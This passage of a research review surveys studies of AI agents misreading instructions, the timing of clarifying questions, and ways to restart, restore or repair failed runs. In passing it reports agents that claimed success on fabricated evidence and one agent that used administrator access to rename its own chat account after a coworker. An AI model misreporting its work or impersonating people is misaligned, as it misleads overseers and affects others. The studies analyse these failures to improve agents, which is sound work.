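The director's missing fact fits two of these. *LHAW* puts specialised terms under context and time periods under constraints, and "third quarter" is both.

Pu and colleagues then ran agents on the incomplete tasks to see how much each deletion mattered. Gulati and colleagues used 84 of these tasks. The agents had always failed 37 of them, had mixed results on 28, and reliably completed the other 19 without the missing fact, so clarification can add little to those 19 whenever it arrives.

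### The commitment bound

The value of information, or VOI, is the rise in an agent's success rate when it receives the missing fact, compared with never receiving it. Gulati and colleagues propose a limit on this value at time t:

VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(t)).

VOI(0) is the value of having the fact from the start. C(t), or commitment, is the share of steps so far that depend on the fact. When C(t) is 60%, a clarification is worth at most 40% of VOI(0).

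The researchers expected the agent to commit to goals and context early, because almost every later step follows from them. They expected clarifications about inputs to lose value more gradually, since only some steps use the data and the agent may find the right file by exploring. A constraint given late might even do harm by conflicting with finished work.

The bound assumes that an agent cannot undo its steps, but the sales agent can. After step 2, one of its two steps depends on the meaning of "quarter", so C is 0.5 and the bound limits a correction to half its original value, even though the agent could change one line and lose nothing. By step 5, C has fallen to 0.2 and the bound has risen to 80%, although the agent is no easier to correct than at step 2. The formula suits irreversible steps, such as sending an email, better than it suits drafts and queries.

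### Supplying the fact partway through

The experiment covered three collections of tasks. MCP-Atlas has short tasks that need several software tools, TheAgentCompany simulates office work, and SWE-Bench Pro tests agents on repairing real software. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash attempted all three, and DeepSeek V3.2 attempted only MCP-Atlas.

Each model worked on each task under seven conditions. It received the full instructions, never received the missing fact, or received it 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through. There were three attempts per condition and more than 6,000 runs in total. A model passed a task if at least one of its three attempts succeeded.

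The agents could not ask questions. Instead, the missing fact arrived in a message from the user, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The message came at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the average number of actions that the same model needed with full instructions. If the sales agent needed 40 actions, the message would come at action 4, 12, 20, 28 or 36. The MCP-Atlas tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so "10%" there means after the first or second action.

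The clearest results are for missing goals on MCP-Atlas. Without clarification the success rate was 0.40, and with full instructions it was 0.80, so VOI(0) is 0.40. Rearranging the bound gives a ceiling on commitment:

C(t) ≤ 1 − VOI(t) / VOI(0).

At 10% of the run, for example, VOI is 0.78 − 0.40 = 0.38, and the ceiling is 1 − 0.38/0.40 = 0.05.

| When the goal arrived | Success rate | Gain over no clarification | Share of full value kept | Ceiling on commitment |
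|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.78 | 0.38 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.10 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.04 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 70% | 0.39 | −0.01 | None | No limit below 1 |
| 90% | 0.39 | −0.01 | None | No limit below 1 |

The share of steps that depended on the goal, or commitment, could have been much lower than the 0.75 ceiling. The agents could have lost value for another reason, such as failing to revise their work properly after the message. The researchers never measured commitment directly, so these results cannot confirm the bound.

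In one of these tasks, the user wanted data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet. Without clarification, the models chose JSON, a format for exchanging data between programs, when the user meant CSV, a plain table. When the clarification came early, they went straight to CSV. When it came halfway through the run, two of the three models described had to discard three to five actions, and when it came 90% of the way through, all three had already finished in the wrong format. As in the sales report example, the agents had already misread the request when the later messages arrived.

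The success rates for goals come from only 18 model-task pairs. They correspond to 14 successes at 10%, 9 at 30%, 8 at 50% and 7 at each of the last two times, so the steep drop after the first action or two is a difference of five pairs.

### Where the tables disagree with the summary

According to the paper's summary, goal information loses nearly all its value after 10% of the run, input information keeps its value until about 50%, and any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. The full results only partly support these claims. The numbers in this table are success rates, and the percentages show how far into the run the missing fact arrived.

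| Tasks and missing fact | Never | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| MCP-Atlas, constraint | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| TheAgentCompany, goal | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
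| TheAgentCompany, input | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

MCP-Atlas is the only benchmark where clarifying the goal had to happen early to help. On SWE-Bench Pro, a goal supplied 90% of the way through the run still gave about two-thirds of its full benefit. On TheAgentCompany, supplying the goal partway through never helped, perhaps because the tasks were so hard that even full instructions rarely led to success.

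Input information does not clearly keep its value longer than goal information. On MCP-Atlas, providing it 30% or 50% of the way through a run raised success by only 0.03 out of a possible 0.24, or about an eighth of its full value, whereas goal information provided at 30% kept a quarter.

On SWE-Bench Pro, every kind of information still helped at 90%, which is the clearest evidence against the claim that late information is worse than none. Of the 22 results for messages at 70% or 90%, across all kinds of information and all collections, twelve are above the rate with no clarification, four equal it and six are below it, three of those by only 0.01. A late message can still do harm. In one office task, agents learned halfway through that all figures had to be in thousands, and some introduced rounding errors as they converted finished work.

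A clarification may lose its value faster on SWE-Bench Pro than the results suggest. Agents given full instructions finished some of its tasks in a single action, so all five messages came at the same point, which flattens the curve. But late corrections probably do work better there than in tasks whose early actions settle the outcome, because agents can edit code again before they submit it.

In the paper's tests, clarification had a statistically significant benefit only when goals or constraints were missing, agents always failed the task without help, and the clarification came no later than 30% of the way through the run. When input or context was missing, clarification had no significant benefit at any point tested, even at 10%.

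The researchers also argue that timing effects depend mainly on the task rather than the model, because different models' results rank in a similar order. The rankings were most alike on TheAgentCompany (Kendall's τ of 0.78 to 0.87, where 1 means identical rankings). But timing made almost no difference there, so the rankings probably matched because the same tasks were hard for the different models.

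These results are of limited use for the sales report. If the financial calendar counts as a constraint, MCP-Atlas can't show how quickly a clarification loses its value, because full instructions gave no advantage there. If it counts as context, the evidence comes from only 5 pairings on MCP-Atlas and 12 on SWE-Bench Pro.

### Work done before the clarification

Late clarification can waste work even when the agent eventually succeeds. Gulati and colleagues measured this waste by counting the actions that an agent took before the clarification but not in its run with full instructions.

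| Tasks | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany (share of earlier actions) | 0% | 9.6% | 13.7% | 17.6% | 21.7% |
| MCP-Atlas (share of earlier actions) | 38.4% | 39.7% | 49.2% | 52.6% | 52.9% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (number of actions) | 0.7 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 8.3 | 10.4 |

The number of wasted actions grows faster than the shares do, because the number of earlier actions grows too. A 40-step run with the office rates would waste about 1 action by step 12 and about 8 by step 36. The sales report is a worse case, because 32 of its first 36 steps depend on the wrong dates.

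The figures are upper limits on waste. An agent that doesn't know which table holds the customer records may look through several, and what it learns can help it later. The 38% on MCP-Atlas after only an action or two is also unlikely to be real waste, because providing goal information at that point still recovered almost the full success rate. The increase from 38% to 53% is probably a better guide to how much waste delay causes.

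### When models choose to ask

In a separate test, Gulati and colleagues let three models ask questions during 100 sessions each on TheAgentCompany. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. One of GPT-5.2's questions was almost exactly the one the sales agent needed: "Should I use the FY25 Q1 data or the calendar year Q1?"

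The instructions warned that critical information might be missing and told the models to ask for it, so their questions were not quite unprompted. Even so, the models asked in only a quarter of the sessions. GPT-5.2's 52% rate is hard to call excessive when every task had a fact removed, though the paper describes the model as asking too much. An earlier answer brought no measurable benefit in the office tasks the models were actually doing. The paper also describes GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as asking about goals too late, but it bases this mostly on the MCP-Atlas curve rather than on those office tasks.

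Pu and colleagues found that the same models asked much more often on tasks from the same collection, with rates of 87% for GPT-5.2, 79% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 32% for Gemini 3 Flash. On SWE-Bench Pro, the rates were 81%, 11% and 0%. How often a model asks seems to depend heavily on the tasks and the set-up.

Pu and colleagues also varied how busy the user seemed. When they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was waiting to help, it asked 266 questions across 300 runs, and its average partial score rose by 25.6 points. When they said the user was a busy executive, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. The extra 142 questions brought another 8.9 points.

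A language model reviewed the runs in which agents asked questions. It flagged a timing or strategy problem in at most 4% of them, but too little clarification in 21% to 31%. It flagged too much clarification in 38% of GPT-5.2's runs with questions.

### Asking too much or too little

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, built a score that penalises both faults. Their 300 database and software tasks each contain three to five gaps, which may be missing facts, ambiguous requests or contradictions. An agent has to resolve all of them to succeed. Precision, P, is the share of its questions that address a real gap, and recall, R, is the share of gaps it resolves by asking. The score is

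Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose an agent has 5 gaps to resolve and asks 50 questions, 4 of which each resolve a different gap. Its recall is 4/5 = 0.8, but its precision is only 4/50 = 0.08, so it scores about 0.15.

With full information, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks. When it had to ask for what was missing, it resolved 61% of the gaps and solved 39% of the tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex's success rate fell from 86% to 5%, and it resolved only 14% of the gaps. The GPT models mostly proceeded on wrong beliefs without noticing that information was missing. Claude more often recognised that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

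Asking every question at the start would not have solved this, because most gaps become visible only after some exploration. When the researchers removed Claude's access to the database, leaving it only the task description, the share of gaps it resolved fell from 61% to 11%. The drop was smallest for contradictions, since both conflicting statements were often in the description itself.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two procedures for asking clarifying questions, using 100 tasks based on paid software jobs and a language model as the client. In the standard procedure, the agent inspects the available files and asks its questions before it writes any code. In the alternative, it can switch between asking and coding. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 49% of the tasks when it asked first and 26% when it could switch. GLM-5.3 Flash completed 39% and 13%, respectively.

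The agents that could switch also gave worse answers about what the client wanted, even though they had more opportunity to find out. Li and colleagues suggest that these agents confused old assumptions with new requirements. They may also have asked less once they had started coding. The test covered only two models, both among the weaker ones in the study, but its result fits the HiL-Bench finding that agents do better when they look around first, then ask, then build. In the sales report, a good time to ask would have been around step 5, after the agent had seen the data and before it wrote the query.

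Even early questions don't fully make up for incomplete instructions. When given all the requirements at the start, GPT-5.6 Luna completed 75% of the tasks and GLM-5.3 Flash completed 71%.

### Newer models and training

Agents have become much better at getting the information they need. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page with 80%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77%. GPT-6 Astra scored 65%, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored 38% and 10%. The benchmark's instructions tell every agent that a knowledgeable person is available, so the scores may not apply to products that discourage questions.

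*HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) found that coding products rarely used their own question tools with default settings. Stronger instructions to ask, combined with an extra question tool, raised the success rate of OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, from 7% to 53%. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, improved from 3% to 15% at most. The timing of questions also varied by harness, with GPT-5.5 asking early in one but exploring more before asking in Codex.

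Training can also improve the choice of questions. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to decide after each tool result whether the agent should ask the user a question. The reward was the increase in the model's log-probability for the user's true goal after it received the answer, so uninformative questions received no reward. Before training, the model asked 4.2 questions per task and the agent's success rate was 14.9%, slightly below the 15.4% it achieved without asking any. After training, the model asked 1.3 questions per task and the agent's success rate was 17.8%.

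This method relies on a tool result to reveal that something is missing, which the sales database would not do.

### Clear instructions that an agent misreads

An agent that misreads a clear instruction has no reason to ask about it. If the director had written "fiscal third quarter" and the agent had overlooked the word "fiscal", a tool for asking questions would not have helped.

Vague wording may have a similar effect. In one test, Pu and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash tasks with a fact either deleted or replaced by a vague phrase such as "the file" or "an appropriate color". It succeeded 30% of the time after deletion and 19% after replacement. They suggest that an agent tends to guess confidently when it reads a vague phrase, but may notice when a fact is missing altogether. The test compared success rates, so it doesn't directly show how often the agent noticed. The director's "third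 quarter" is more like the vague phrase, but all the tasks Pu and colleagues released, including those in the timing experiment, use deletion.

The *SWE-Clar* study comes closer to measuring how often agents misread clear information. After the questions to the client had ended, a separate copy of each agent explained what the client wanted. Depending on the model, the copy answered incorrectly on 2.8% to 6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully explained by then. For GPT-6 Astra, the figure was 3.2%, or 8 of 249. Some of these errors may come from forgetting a detail rather than misreading it. Across all requirements, the finished software passed the relevant tests 34% to 68% of the time when the answer was wrong, compared with 86% to 91% when it was right.

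Correcting such an error takes someone who knows what the instruction meant, and just saying that the result is wrong may not be enough. When Cuadron and Gupta told coding agents only that their work had failed verification, the agents fixed between a tenth and a third of their mistakes. When they also told the agents which test had failed, the agents fixed between a quarter and a half. The sales agent would have the same difficulty. If told "This report is wrong", it might suspect the data, the regions or the arithmetic, whereas it would know to check the dates in its plan if told "the third quarter ends in October".

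## Restarting, restoring and repairing a misread run

Once a run has gone wrong, someone can restart it, restore it to an earlier state, or repair the part that is wrong. Agents working without help usually do none of these well.

### What agents do after lock-in

Zhao and colleagues sorted the 1,184 failed terminal runs by the activity that took up most of the agent's steps after lock-in.

| What the agent mostly did | Share of failed runs | Share of all wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
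|---|---|---|---|
| Gave up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Tried to repair the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Ran checks that could not change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claimed success on fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

The most expensive runs were those in which the agent knew something was wrong but misdiagnosed it. It kept trying because each repair made sense for the fault it had in mind. The sales agent never suspects a fault, and its tests in steps 28 to 34 cannot change the outcome. If the director replied only that the figures looked wrong, the agent might well start repairing the wrong problem too, for example by searching the database for missing sales.

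A run can still succeed after an error, and in 71% of the successful runs the agent recovered from at least one. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps and failed ones 12, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that agents should limit how long they spend on a repair. The difference is weak evidence for a limit, because a successful recovery ends as soon as it works, while a failed one continues until the agent gives up or runs out of budget. Failed attempts would therefore tend to be longer even if the tenth step of a repair were as likely to work as the first.

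### Responses that keep the wrong belief

Noticing a problem often doesn't lead to a repair. In the 95 failed multi-agent runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, something flagged a deviation in 29 (31%). The agent at fault or its orchestrator did so in 17 of these, a tool or verifier in 9, and another agent in 3. Agents responded in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan. Four responses removed part of the wrong state, and none removed all of it.

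Magentic-One's orchestrator keeps a ledger of progress and can flag a loop. The new plan made after a loop typically changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the loop, and the loop then returned in a different form.

The zero is partly a result of the method, because Claude recorded only faults that led to the final failure and so left out any that an agent had fully repaired. In most of the 11 runs where Claude placed the origin later than the human label, the labelled step was a real error that the agents later fixed. The study is therefore good evidence of how repairs fail, but not of their failure rate.

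### When a fresh start is worth more

Shen and colleagues use prefix value, the agent's chance of success if resumed from a given step, to decide when to abandon a run. Let B be the total number of steps allowed, and R(B − t) the chance that a fresh run succeeds within the steps that remain after step t. The agent should restart at the first step where

R(B − t) − V(h_t) ≥ μ.

The experiments used a margin μ of 0.10. Suppose an agent has 100 steps and its prefix value falls to 0.15 at step 10. If a fresh run has a 0.45 chance of success within the remaining 90 steps, the agent should restart. If the same fall comes at step 70, a fresh run has only 30 steps and might have a 0.05 chance of success, so continuing is better, though success is unlikely either way.

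Only 30 of the 47 failed runs had a step where restarting met this condition. The agent averaged 61 steps per run, so a late restart rarely left enough time. Restarting would be worthwhile more often for someone willing to give each restart a full new budget.

The researchers first applied the rule to the curves they had already measured. On the tasks that the agent solved only sometimes, the rule raised the expected success rate from 0.44 to 0.57. They then made 240 real restarts, eight for each of the 30 runs, at step 7 on average. The success rate was 0.39, compared with an estimated 0.26 if the agent had continued. The predicted rate was 0.45, but some shortfall was likely because the rule selects the moments when a noisy estimate makes a fresh run look good.

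Restarting at the step a judge had marked lowered the expected success rate by 0.03 to 0.08. In failed runs, the judges often marked a step too late, after 44 steps on average for o3. The GPT-6 judges also marked mistakes in most successful runs, and needlessly restarting one of those runs lowered its expected success rate by 0.46. Restarting every run at step 10 lowered the expected success rate by 0.07, also because it needlessly restarted successful runs.

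These calculations favour the measured rule, because they assume that it never restarts a run that is about to succeed. The rule is also impractical for a live agent, since measuring one run's curve took hundreds of attempts. For the smaller agent, Qwen3.5-9B, the calculated gain was only 0.05, because the agent solved just a third of its tasks and rarely did so quickly.

### What a new run should inherit

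A live system has to predict failure before the run ends. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to do this for software repair. This monitor reads the task and the eight most recent steps, then estimates whether the run will fail. The researchers can set the approximate share of otherwise successful runs that it may stop by mistake. With that share set at 5% and no restarts, the monitor saved 20.4% of the tokens that Qwen3.6-27B would have used.

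For restarts, they let the monitor stop more runs and compared two ways of starting again. In a cold restart, the new run received nothing from the old one. The other method gave the new run the old code edits, initially switched off and described in the instructions as unverified, which the agent could inspect, apply or discard.

The table shows results for Qwen3.6-27B at the 25% setting. The counts are calculated from the paper's percentages and cover 100 tasks with five runs each. Without intervention, the agent succeeded in 66.6% of runs. The monitor stopped 194 of the 500 runs, of which 114 would have failed and 80 would have succeeded.

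| | Cold restart | Restart with old edits available |
|---|---|---|
| Failures turned into successes | 23 of 114 | 33 of 114 |
| Successes turned into failures | 22 of 80 | 7 of 80 |
| Net gain | 1 run | 26 runs |
| Final success rate | 66.8% | 71.8% |
| Extra tokens | 18.2% | 43.8% |

Keeping the old edits led to 25 more successful runs than a cold restart. Of these, 15 were already on course to succeed and would have failed after a cold restart, while the other 10 were on course to fail. The edits therefore helped mainly by limiting the damage from false alarms, where the system stopped a run that would have succeeded. Before restarting a run, the system lets it continue until it has gone five steps without another edit, so the saved edits from a run that was about to succeed may already have contained the whole fix.

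Wang, Lyu and colleagues chose not to give the new run a written summary of the old one because they had noticed that summaries tie the new agent to the old one's faulty reasoning. They present this as a reason for the design, not as a measured result. A summary of the sales run would probably include the explicit claim that the third quarter runs from July to September. Finished work can pass on the same mistake less explicitly. A new agent that inherited a query split at 1 July might take the date as a sign of what the director wanted.

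The researchers also tested having the stronger Claude Sonnet 4 comment on the agent's errors as it worked, without stopping the run. This raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-9B by 4.2 points but lowered that of Qwen3.6-27B by 3.2. The researchers suggest that the comments disrupted the more capable agent's reasoning.

### Going back to a saved state

Restoring a saved state keeps the work done before the fault, so the agent may have less to redo than if it started again. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the task brief or the rule for when to stop, and they expected the restored agent to repeat it. In the other 4, the error had reached state that the agent shared with others, which restoring one agent does not change.

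Nobody tested these judgements by running the agents again. An agent's choices vary, so one restored to the point before it wrote a bad plan may write a better one. The figure of 56 may therefore be too high where the agent wrote the plan itself. It is more convincing where the brief was defective, because the restored agent would read the same brief. The sales agent's case is somewhere between these, because its state after step 1 contains the ambiguous request but no wrong dates.

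A saved state is also useless until something shows that the agent should return to it. Wang, Wen and colleagues listed the controls that would have both detected each fault and reached the affected state, and saved states met both conditions in only 1 of 95 runs.

Even a well-timed restore may leave effects on outside systems. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company where an agent had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where a code repository was. The agent, which was logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different coworker and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would have let it look for the right person, but its account would have kept the new name and the wrong coworker would still have had the message. None of the 95 runs had effects like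 these, so the figure of 35 is probably too optimistic for agents that send messages or change shared records.

Repeating a step can add to the damage. A restored agent may have no record of a payment it has already made. It writes the request again from scratch, so the bank's system may not recognise it as a repeat. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite the UndoBench benchmark, where agents that simply retried after losing a confirmation duplicated the outside effect in 53% of trials. In another benchmark, LIMBO, attaching an identifying key to every write reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%.

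Some newer recovery tools hold outgoing actions in a queue until they pass a check. Others record an action that would offset each change, such as a refund for a payment. An offsetting action can fail, and no tool can take back an email once someone has read it.

### Repairing one note at a time

Selective repair keeps the run and removes only the notes that are probably wrong. Morosini and colleagues developed a method for assistants that keep their notes as a list of constraints, such as the requirements for a flight. When the user refuses a proposal, the method looks at each remaining option and identifies which notes would have to be wrong for that option to be right.

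In a simplified version, each note starts with a 90% chance of being right. The belief b(x) that x is the option the user wants is proportional to

0.9^(notes that x meets) × 0.1^(notes that x breaks),

scaled so that the beliefs in all the options the user has not refused add up to 1. If cᵢ(x) is 1 when option x meets note i and 0 when it does not, the probability that note i is wrong is

sᵢ = Σ b(x) × (1 − cᵢ(x)).

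Each note's score is the total belief in the options that the note rules out. The assistant takes the note with the highest score and compares that score with two thresholds. If the score is below the lower threshold, the assistant keeps the note and carries on. If it is above the upper threshold, the assistant removes the note without asking the user. If it is between the two, the assistant asks the user to confirm the note.

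In the earlier example with six flights, the assistant's notes are "before 6 p.m.", "direct" and "under $200". The first note is wrong because the user wanted a flight no earlier than 6 p.m. The assistant has offered flight C, and the user has refused it.

| Flight | Notes it breaks | Belief after the user refuses C | Belief after the user also refuses A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 0.80 | 0 |
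| B | Direct | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| D | Before 6 p.m. | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| E | Before 6 p.m., direct | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| F | Before 6 p.m., under $200 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

This example uses illustrative thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8. After the first refusal, the scores are 0.11 for the time, 0.10 for "direct" and 0.01 for the price. All are below 0.2, so the assistant keeps its notes and offers flight A. When the user refuses that too, the scores rise to 0.55, 0.50 and 0.05. The assistant asks whether the flight should leave before 6 p.m., learns that it should not, and removes the note.

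With that answer, the other two notes each score 0.09, so the assistant keeps both. Flight D is the only flight that meets both and that the user has not refused. The repair took one refused flight and one question. Restarting would mean asking for all three requirements again, and the assistant could misunderstand any of the answers.

Morosini and colleagues tested the full method in a guessing game in which Llama 3.1 8B asked yes-or-no questions to identify an animal, food, object or place. After a wrong guess, selective repair needed an average of 8.1 further exchanges to reach the right answer, while restarting needed 41.8. Selective repair needed 46% to 79% fewer exchanges than the best alternative in each category.

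Most of the alternatives had to ask the user about every note they suspected, whereas selective repair could also remove notes without asking. When selective repair also had to ask every time, it saved 35% to 50%, which is a better measure of how well the scores find the wrong note.

Restarting did much better in a test based on conversations about hotels, restaurants and attractions, though it still took more exchanges (3.2) than selective repair (2.6) or removing suspect notes without ever asking (2.1). These conversations had two or three relevant exchanges on average, and the assistant always understood the new answers correctly, so it lost little by throwing away a good note. Checking a note first makes more sense when the information would be hard to collect again.

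The model that made the misreadings was poor at finding them. In the guessing game, recovery took 21.2 exchanges when Llama chose which notes to check, compared with 12.5 when the choice was based on the scores. Llama 3.1 8B is a small, old model, and a stronger one might do better.

The method needs a list of possible intentions that includes the right one, a user who doesn't change their mind, and reliable answers to its questions. The sales agent has no list of every report the director might want. Morosini and colleagues suggest that a language model could propose candidates, including some that contradict the notes. But the model would have to include fiscal quarters among them, and it would start proposing candidates only after the director rejected the report.

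### Restart or repair for the sales report

Restarting can fix a misreading only if the agent sometimes reads the same request correctly. If q is the chance that a fresh run does so, the chance that at least one of k independent fresh runs does is

1 − (1 − q)^k.

If the sales agent chooses fiscal quarters three times in ten, one restart has a 30% chance of producing the right reading, and five restarts have an 83% chance of producing it at least once. Somebody must still recognise the right report among the five. In the software experiments, automatic tests did this, but every version of the sales report would pass the sales agent's own tests.

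If the wording misleads the agent every time, q is 0 and restarting doesn't help. Shen and colleagues' main agent solved 77 of its 150 tasks on all eight attempts, 28 on none, and the other 45 on some. These figures cover failures of every kind, but a request that the agent always misreads would be among the tasks it never solves. For such a request, the agent needs new information, such as a reply from the director or a copy of the company's financial calendar.

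Suppose the director reads the finished report and replies that the third quarter runs from August to October. The agent can now keep much of its work.

| Steps | What it can keep | What it must change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3–5 | Its knowledge of the data and the database connection | Nothing |
| 2 | The outline of the plan | Q2 becomes May to July, Q3 becomes August to October |
| 6–12 | The structure of the query | The query covers 1 May to 31 October and splits at 1 August |
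| 13–27 | The code and layout of the tables and charts | The data and month labels |
| 28–34 | The test that regions add up to the company total | The dates in the other tests |
| 35–40 | The format of the summary | "Rose 5%" becomes "fell 10%" |

The wrong dates affect 36 of the 40 steps, but the agent can correct those steps in fewer than 36. If the query and charts take their dates from a single setting, it can change that setting and run most of the code again.

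A partial repair could produce a new error. The saved query results end on 30 September, so if the agent only regrouped them, its third quarter would contain just August and September. Sales would appear to fall by 43%, from 11.0 million to 6.3 million, instead of by 10%. The test for three full months would catch this, but only after the agent had updated the test with the new dates.

If the old dates are scattered through many files, a fresh run with the director's correction in its instructions may be safer, even though it repeats sound work. The new run should start with the description of the database but not the old plan or summary. If the director has already forwarded the first report to the board, somebody will have to send the board a correction.

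## Which checks catch a misreading, and where to place them

The sales agent's tests could not catch its misreading because the test dates came from the agent's own plan. The agent needed to check its work against something that reflected what the director meant.

### Four things to compare the work with

A check can compare an agent's work with its own working state, the environment, the original request or the user's answer. The table shows each comparison applied to the misread sales report.

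| Compared with | Check on the sales report | Result | Errors it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working state | Do the charts use the dates in the plan? | Passes | Contradictions and forgotten decisions |
| Environment | Does the sales table cover July to September? | Passes | False beliefs about files and tools |
| Original request | Is this a third-quarter sales report by region? | Passes | Words the agent overlooked or dropped |
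| User | "Does Q3 run from July to September?" | Fails | Any misreading the user can see |

The agent's tests query the company's real database, but their expected answers come from the agent's working state, so the tests still count as a comparison with that state.

Checking the environment can catch a misreading if someone has recorded the user's meaning there, for example in the company's financial calendar or last quarter's report. The agent had no reason to open either document, but a standing instruction to look up every business term in a request before using it would give it one.

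Rereading the request can recover a word the agent missed, but it can't settle what "third quarter" means. Asking the user can settle it, but only if the question states the agent's interpretation. The director would say yes to "Shall I go ahead with the third-quarter report?" even if the agent had the wrong dates in mind.

### Controls judged against past failures

The broadest comparison of checks comes from 95 failed multi-agent runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied. For each run, Claude listed the checks that could have caught the fault, then picked the most direct one.

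| Control | What it does | Runs it could have reached | Runs where it was the most direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judge | Reads evidence the agents did not use | 70 (74%) | 11 |
| Task contract | Fixes the goal and scope at the start | 64 (67%) | 17 |
| Environment recheck | Tests beliefs against the environment before the agent acts | 41 (43%) | 17 |
| Stopping rule | Ends loops and stalled runs | 38 (40%) | 14 |
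| Source rule | Rejects stored facts that have no source | 36 (38%) | 20 |
| Human review | Puts the work in front of a person | 31 (33%) | 0 |
| Tests | Compare outputs with expected results | 20 (21%) | 8 |

These are judgements about past runs, and nobody reran the agents with any of the controls in place. The 74% for independent judges is close to the 72% of runs that contained evidence against the error, so it mostly shows how often a judge would have had something to find. Real reviewers may still miss that evidence, and the models that reviewed code for Cuadron and Gupta did barely better than chance.

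A task contract would probably have helped in the 10 runs where a manager agent passed on a garbled task, since the other agents could have compared their instructions with the real question. It is less obviously useful for the sales report, because if the agent wrote the contract itself, it would put July to September in the contract, and every later check against those dates would pass.

### Restating the request

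Before starting work, an agent can write out what it thinks the user wants, including any choices it made on its own. For example, "I will compare 1 July–30 September with 1 April–30 June" shows the director which periods the agent chose. "I will prepare the third-quarter sales report by region" would not reveal a misreading, because it repeats the ambiguous phrase.

The closest trial, *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), turned automatically graded tasks into conversations in which a simulated user adds, replaces and withdraws requirements. Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, fully solved 58% to 64% of the 125 tasks when they received the final request directly, and 18% to 26% after the most heavily revised conversations.

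The researchers then had a separate model keep a list of the requirements still in force. This model removed withdrawn requirements, along with any conclusions based on them, and gave the list to the agent before the agent answered. These are the mean scores for Qwen3.5-122B, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the agent received | Mean score |
|---|---|
| The conversation | 0.367 |
| A compressed conversation, from two different harnesses | 0.354 and 0.392 |
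| The conversation and the other model's list | 0.467 |
| The conversation and a fully correct list | 0.549 |

Writing the requirements down helped, but shortening the conversation did little. Even with a correct list, the score stayed well below the 0.778 that Zhang and colleagues report when the final request arrives in a single message. Older material in the context can apparently still mislead an agent that has been given the correct reading.

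The list worked because the user had stated every requirement somewhere, and the tracking model only had to work out which were current. The director never said which months to use. A model listing the director's requirements would have to copy "third quarter" or guess the months, so the list would help only if the director read it.

### Agreeing on examples

The director and the agent could also agree on a few example results before the work starts, such as which quarter a particular sale belongs to. Some examples are much more useful than others.

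| Date of sale | Agent's reading | Director's reading |
|---|---|---|
| 15 June | Q2 | Q2 |
| 15 July | Q3 | Q2 |
| 15 August | Q3 | Q3 |
| 15 October | Not in the report | Q3 |

Examples near the edges of a definition are better than typical ones for catching a misreading. Only the July and October sales expose the misreading in this case. An agent might well choose an August sale as a typical third-quarter example, and the director would agree that it belongs in the quarter.

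*LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence for this practice. The benchmark has 20 large programming tasks that would take an expert more than 1,000 minutes each, on average. People wrote the tests from the requirement documents alone. The researchers gave two coding agents several kinds of help.

| Help | Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 |
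|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% passed, 8.8 minutes | 16.7% passed, 17.6 minutes |
| Test results, over three rounds | 40.0%, 26.7 minutes | 55.0%, 43.8 minutes |
| A plan written by a person | 41.7%, 10.7 minutes | 58.3%, 15.4 minutes |
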